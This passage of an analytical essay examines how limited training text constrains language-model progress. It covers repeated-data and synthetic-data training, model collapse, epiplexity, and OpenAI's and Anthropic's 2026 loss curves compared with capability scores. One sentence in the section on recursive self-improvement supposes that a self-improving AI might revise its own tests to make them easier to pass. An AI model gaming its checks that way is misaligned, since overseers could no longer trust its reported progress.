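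The limits are extrapolations, but a real ensemble of five models matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. Ordinary training at this scale is therefore well above any lower bound.

The improvement appears to be in the constant, not the exponent. Kim, Kotha and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law for each of the three recipes. The exponents all lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and the estimates of the irreducible loss between 1.89 and 1.96. At an exponent of 0.235, halving the excess loss takes 19 times as much text, so a factor of 5.17 reduces it by about 32%. However, each fit used only four sample sizes, spanning a factor of eight, so the fits could easily have missed a modest difference in exponents.

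Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, obtained further gains by tuning the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates of its weights. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which probably discourages memorisation. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, tuning raised the best number of passes over the text from 8 to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98. When Min also cut the documents into new sequences on every pass and applied weight decay to the part of the model that represents the vocabulary, the best number of passes rose to 32, but the loss fell only to 2.95. For a model a tenth of the size, the best number was 240.

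Time then becomes the obstacle, because small batches require many sequential updates and extra processors can speed these up only to some extent. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, could take more than 20 years to get close to its best loss.

### Text that models write themselves

When real text runs out, a model can write more. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, such as the true yield function, let D be the records, and let Y be anything that a learner computes from D, including a trillion artificial records. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, is then

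I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D).

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Adding Y to D doesn't increase the information about M either. Fano's lower bound on the error depends on the data only through this information, so artificial records don't change the bound's exponent or constant.

Suppose the agronomist estimates a variety's average yield from 100 harvests, generates 10,000 artificial harvests around that estimate, and estimates the average again from the artificial harvests alone. With a noise variance of 0.25, the expected squared error is 0.0025 for the first estimate and 0.002525 for the second.

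Artificial data can still help a learner that has not made full use of the real data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same design on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model did considerably better than the first, possibly because it acts like an ensemble of two models, which uses the same information more efficiently.

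Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, bases an argument against an imminent intelligence explosion on this kind of reasoning. Suppose a language model with output distribution Q trains a successor R purely on its own output. The successor's average log loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only the second term depends on R, and it is smallest, at zero, when R equals Q. The ideal successor is therefore an exact copy of the original.

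A real successor is likely to be less diverse than its predecessor. If each generation reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, some rare outputs disappear by chance and never return. Zenil measures diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ, and shows that this probability falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. With N = 1,000, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

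An earlier version of the paper argued that collapse is inevitable if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The current version gives a counterexample. Suppose each generation exactly matches a mixture of real data and its predecessor's output, and the share of real data at step t is 1/(t+2). After t steps, the discrepancy from the real distribution has shrunk to 1/(t+1) of its original size. If the share is 1/(t+2)² instead, the discrepancy never falls below half its original size. The discrepancy shrinks to zero only if the shares add up to infinity.

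Zenil concludes that recursive improvement needs an outside criterion to distinguish improvements from other changes, and illustrates this with 48 artificial bit sequences. A learner saw the first eight bits of a sequence and tried to infer its rule. When it added its own predictions to the evidence for 14 rounds, its accuracy on later bits stayed at 54%, although its hypotheses always agreed with the evidence it had accepted. When it instead received one true bit per round, at a random position, its accuracy rose to 99%. When it could choose to receive the bit it was least certain about, its accuracy reached 100%. These gains are to be expected, because the successful learners received more real data.

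### Answers that a program can check

Zenil's argument has a large exception, which the paper acknowledges, for data that can be checked independently of the model. The rules of chess determine who has won, running a program shows whether it passes its tests, and a proof checker can reject any invalid step. With such checks, a model can improve even if it generates all its own examples.

The data-processing inequality still holds here, but it no longer limits the learner. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best moves in every position, so a learner with unlimited computing power could work out those moves without seeing any games. In minimax terms, the function class contains only one function, so the minimax risk is zero at n = 0. A real learner falls short of perfect play because it has too little computing power, and more records of human games are not the only way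 to improve it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea and is probably the strongest reply to Zenil, though it was not written as one. It discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. By the usual measures, AlphaZero's large network contains hardly more information than a short description of the rules and the training procedure, because those measures assume an observer with unlimited computation.

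A calculation can create information for an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one, so nearly every bit is unpredictable to such an observer. Someone with unlimited computing time could try every key, so for them the string contains no more information than the key.

Unpredictable bits are useless to a learner, so Finzi and colleagues define a separate measure of learnable structure, called epiplexity. Among all models that run within a time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the model itself. Epiplexity is the length of that model.

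One test of the idea used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row repeatedly updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost immediately. Under a second, the result remained unpredictable and they learned nothing. Under a third, the loss fell slowly and they learned a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short, so the length of a program doesn't determine how much a limited learner can learn from its output.

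Zenil makes a similar distinction between the information that data contain and the part that a learner can extract with a given amount of computation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zenil's remaining objection is that the goal of chess never changes, whereas an intelligence explosion would require progress on many tasks, including some where the tests also need improvement. A system that revises its own tests might make them easier to pass. Epiplexity doesn't resolve Zenil's objection, because structure that a model learns from one source may be useless for the task at hand.

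Still, one fixed test can support a lot of progress. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. The definitions and axioms already determined the answer, so finding it required no new measurements of the world.

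It was one of many such cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The AI systems had also learned from a large body of human mathematics, so these results don't show how far they could have got from the axioms alone.

Learning from checked answers can still take a lot of computation. If a model's error falls as n^(-r), where n is the number of checked attempts, halving the error takes about 2^(1/r) times as much computation with that method. Checks also provide little information when success is rare. A yes-or-no verdict provides one bit if half of all attempts succeed, but only about 0.011 bits on average if one in a thousand does. A model therefore has to be reasonably good at a task before it can learn efficiently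 by trial and error.

No program can check a forecast of next year's wheat harvest or of how patients will respond to a new drug. Data for such tasks must come from the world, however much computation the learner has. Much of AI research lies between these tasks and those that a program can check fully. A program can train a model with each of two methods and compare their losses on text that neither model has seen, but that text is a finite sample of what people write.

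## What the record of loss and capability shows

With a fixed method, a language model improves only if it gets more text, and the supply of text is limited. But the published loss of successive models has fallen faster in 2026 than before, which is possible because developers changed much more than the amount of text.

### How much text there is

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Training sets have grown quickly towards that figure. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a size of only about 9 billion tokens for OpenWebText, which roughly reproduces the training data for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

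The companies with the strongest models rarely publish how much data they train on, but the computation they use gives a rough upper limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used on that token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, which is only a guess, 10^26 operations are enough for about 170 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

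Suppose that excess loss falls as n^(-0.28), where n is the number of training tokens and the exponent is the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Ten times the data then leaves 52% of the excess loss, and halving it takes about 12 times the data. Going from 36 trillion tokens to a stock of 300 trillion would leave 55%. If that stock then grew by 3% a year, as estimates for the web suggest, halving the remaining excess loss would take another 84 years.

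So a developer that relied only on new human text, and never improved its methods, would soon make very slow progress.

### The loss of OpenAI's models

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not see in training. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on this number, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

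KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the recent model.

Most of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

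Pachocki expects models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 to have further abilities that change the field, though he doesn't know which. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

### Why the fall might have sped up

If the method stays fixed and data grows steadily, a power law predicts that loss will fall by less each year, not more. OpenAI must have changed either how it trains its models or how it measures them.

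One possibility is that OpenAI had a backlog. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem in early 2026. The next models could then use two years of accumulated research, as well as computing power that earlier training runs could not use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers the backlog explanation the null hypothesis.

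A backlog would make the loss fall too slowly before 2026 and too quickly afterwards. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so if the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year over the whole period. That is twice METR's slow rate but only about a quarter of the fast one. If there was a backlog, the fast rate should end once OpenAI has used it up, so the next few models will be a good test of this explanation.

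The measurements could also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token is longer and harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could make the early part of the curve look too flat by hiding progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

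The test set is also small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. All the models predict the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, and the differences between models are more reliable than the individual values. But a small sample of one company's code can be unrepresentative. Raschka (2026) mentions in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers adjust the share of code in the training data. Raising that share could lower the loss on code without making the model better at anything else.

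### Anthropic's curve

A second company's record helps distinguish between these explanations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

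*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on different text, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

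This is some evidence for gw's explanation, because a company without a two-year delay should show less of a break, and Anthropic does. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also started falling faster. Larger training runs may be part of the reason, though McCandlish's figure of 10^26 operations suggests they are not all of it.

### The unknown irreducible loss

Even if the measurements are perfect, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 could be a small step or a very large one, depending on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. The table shows how much extra data each step would take under three assumptions about the irreducible loss, if the method stayed the same and the excess loss fell as n^(-0.28).

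| Assumed irreducible loss | Data needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 | Data needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.50 | 4.7 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.65 | 19 times | 37 times |

The figures are only illustrations, because the exponent comes from other text and older networks. In the first row, less than a doubling of the data would produce the 2026 fall in loss. In the last row, that fall removes more than half of the excess loss, and the next fall is even harder to achieve, although it is only half as large. KIberblick reports that Pachocki also raises this problem, noting that small improvements in loss would correspond to large advances close to the minimum.

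The table also shows why the acceleration is hard to interpret without knowing the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is close to the current loss, OpenAI has achieved in months what would have taken an enormous increase in text with its older methods. If it is far below the current loss, the same improvement would have taken a smaller increase in text, but the loss can still fall much further.

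### Better text or better models

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of better training text from that of better models, which the loss record can't do. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han collected a public training corpus and a published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025, and differ in network design and in how the weights are adjusted. Patel and Han then trained models using different combinations of recipe and corpus, varying the amount of computation up to 10^19 operations.

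They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Comparing loss on one text would have been unfair, because that text would resemble some of the corpora more than others. For each change, they estimated how much less computation a model needs to reach the same score.

At 10^19 operations, six years of better corpora reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding a fixed gain for each corpus and each recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

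The experiment probably measures the quality of the corpora, not their size. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. With 10^19 operations, this means training a model of about 300 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText, with 9 billion tokens, would be enough to train it without repeating any text. If Patel and Han trained their models roughly this way, the newer corpora helped because each token was more useful, mainly due to better extraction and filtering.

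A minimax bound for learning from OpenWebText doesn't apply to a different corpus, so a calculation that fixes the exponent and increases n leaves out the entire 12-fold gain.

But the result may not carry over to large models. The experiment used ten million times less computation than a run of 10^26 operations. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, whereas large ones can absorb much more low-quality text. Earlier experiments on data filtering found the same. The factor of 3.7 for better models may be too low, because much research on model design aims to make very large training runs possible, and that benefit doesn't appear in small runs.

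*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only a tenth of the computation at 10^20 operations but three quarters at 10^25. An experiment at 10^19 operations would then miss nearly all of the design's benefit.

The choice of tests could also favour recent corpora. Their developers train filters to select the text that most improves a model's performance. If they judge performance by tests similar to those in OLMES, part of the gain comes from making the training text more like the tests.

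Patel and Han wonder whether this source of progress will run out, since filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Developers are turning to synthetic text, but the experiment didn't test it. On the other hand, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed that improving a corpus consists largely of trying many versions and measuring the results. AI systems could do that work, so progress in data might speed up even though the web hardly grows.

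### When capability rises and loss does not

Lower loss is only one way to make a model more capable. After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

Kaplan's article compares several OpenAI models. The scores, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are from AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

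| Model | Kind | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no reasoning | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | reasoning | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | no reasoning | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

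The ordinary version of the index shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1. That gain took eleven months, but it would have taken three years at the earlier rate of about 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year.

Part of this gap between loss and capability exists because OpenAI measures the loss before reinforcement learning starts. The comparison shows that a great deal of progress came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't capture. It doesn't show that o3 would be no better than GPT-4o at predicting text.

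An average over all tokens can also hide an important improvement. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a program works, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 0.1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only about 0.006. A model that predicts comments and variable names slightly better could achieve the same reduction and still write programs that fail.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that three of four measures of capability rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others. One was METR's time horizon, which more recently has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, uses machine-learning tasks in which a model has no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and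 mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may have been slower.

Loss and capability have also diverged in the other direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but the capability indices show no break then. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the score on the ordinary index rose from 153.3 to 161.1, which is about 13 points a year and almost exactly the earlier trend. Each score is uncertain by around three points, so a modest acceleration is possible. The comparison may also be too early. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing a similar loss for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and the much older GPT-4.5, which would mean that most of the fall came after April.

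METR proposed an explanation on December 5, 2026, in a research note that was reviewed less than its usual reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Because models can write as much as they need on the indices, improvements in the second skill can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two skills in OpenAI's models has changed over time. From 2024 to 2025, better reasoning may have kept the scores rising while pretraining barely improved. In 2026, pretraining may have contributed more and reasoning less, which would leave the total trend unchanged.

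This is plausible, but a straight line then requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. The date of the speed-up also differs between companies. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, that the slope of the capability trend roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks have the same cause, the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic reached later. If so, the overall record contains the same speed-up at two different dates, and anyone who adds the two together would overestimate how fast progress is accelerating.

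### What the record can say about a floor

A minimax bound concerns a method's error as the number of examples grows and the problem stays the same. Successive models from one company differ in the amount and kind of text, the size of the network, the training method and the amount of computation, so the trend in their losses consists of roughly one point from each of many learning curves.

If the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code is 0.5, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is worth 4.7 times as much data. OpenAI could have used 4.7 times as much text with its old methods, used the same amount of text with methods that were 4.7 times as data-efficient, or increased both the text and the data efficiency by a factor of 2.2. All three histories produce the same two losses, but the fall is evidence about the exponent of a learning curve only in the first.

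The faster fall is consistent with a floor, because a floor limits how low the error can go, not how fast it falls. But it doesn't show that a floor is near. If a company reduced its loss considerably without much new text, its earlier models were well above the lowest loss that this text allowed. How far the newer models are above it remains unknown.

More informative data would be fairly easy for the companies to collect. They could train one fixed method on different amounts of the same text and publish the learning curve, from which readers could estimate the exponent and the irreducible loss. Doing the same with last year's method would show whether the new one has a better exponent or only a better constant. The results would be easier to compare if the companies measured loss per character on several kinds of text and reported how many distinct tokens they trained on and how many passes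 they made over them.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. That would help, but Davidson uses made-up numbers to show why comparing models trained with different amounts of computation can still mislead. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But some of them may work well only in large runs. To check, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at fixed computation is a factor of 2.5. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real numbers.

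If a floor were nearby, several quite different methods trained on the same text would all level off at about the same excess loss, and neither larger networks nor averaging many networks would lower it. Nothing in the current record fits this pattern. In the experiments with 200 million tokens by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, larger networks and averaging both still lowered the loss considerably.
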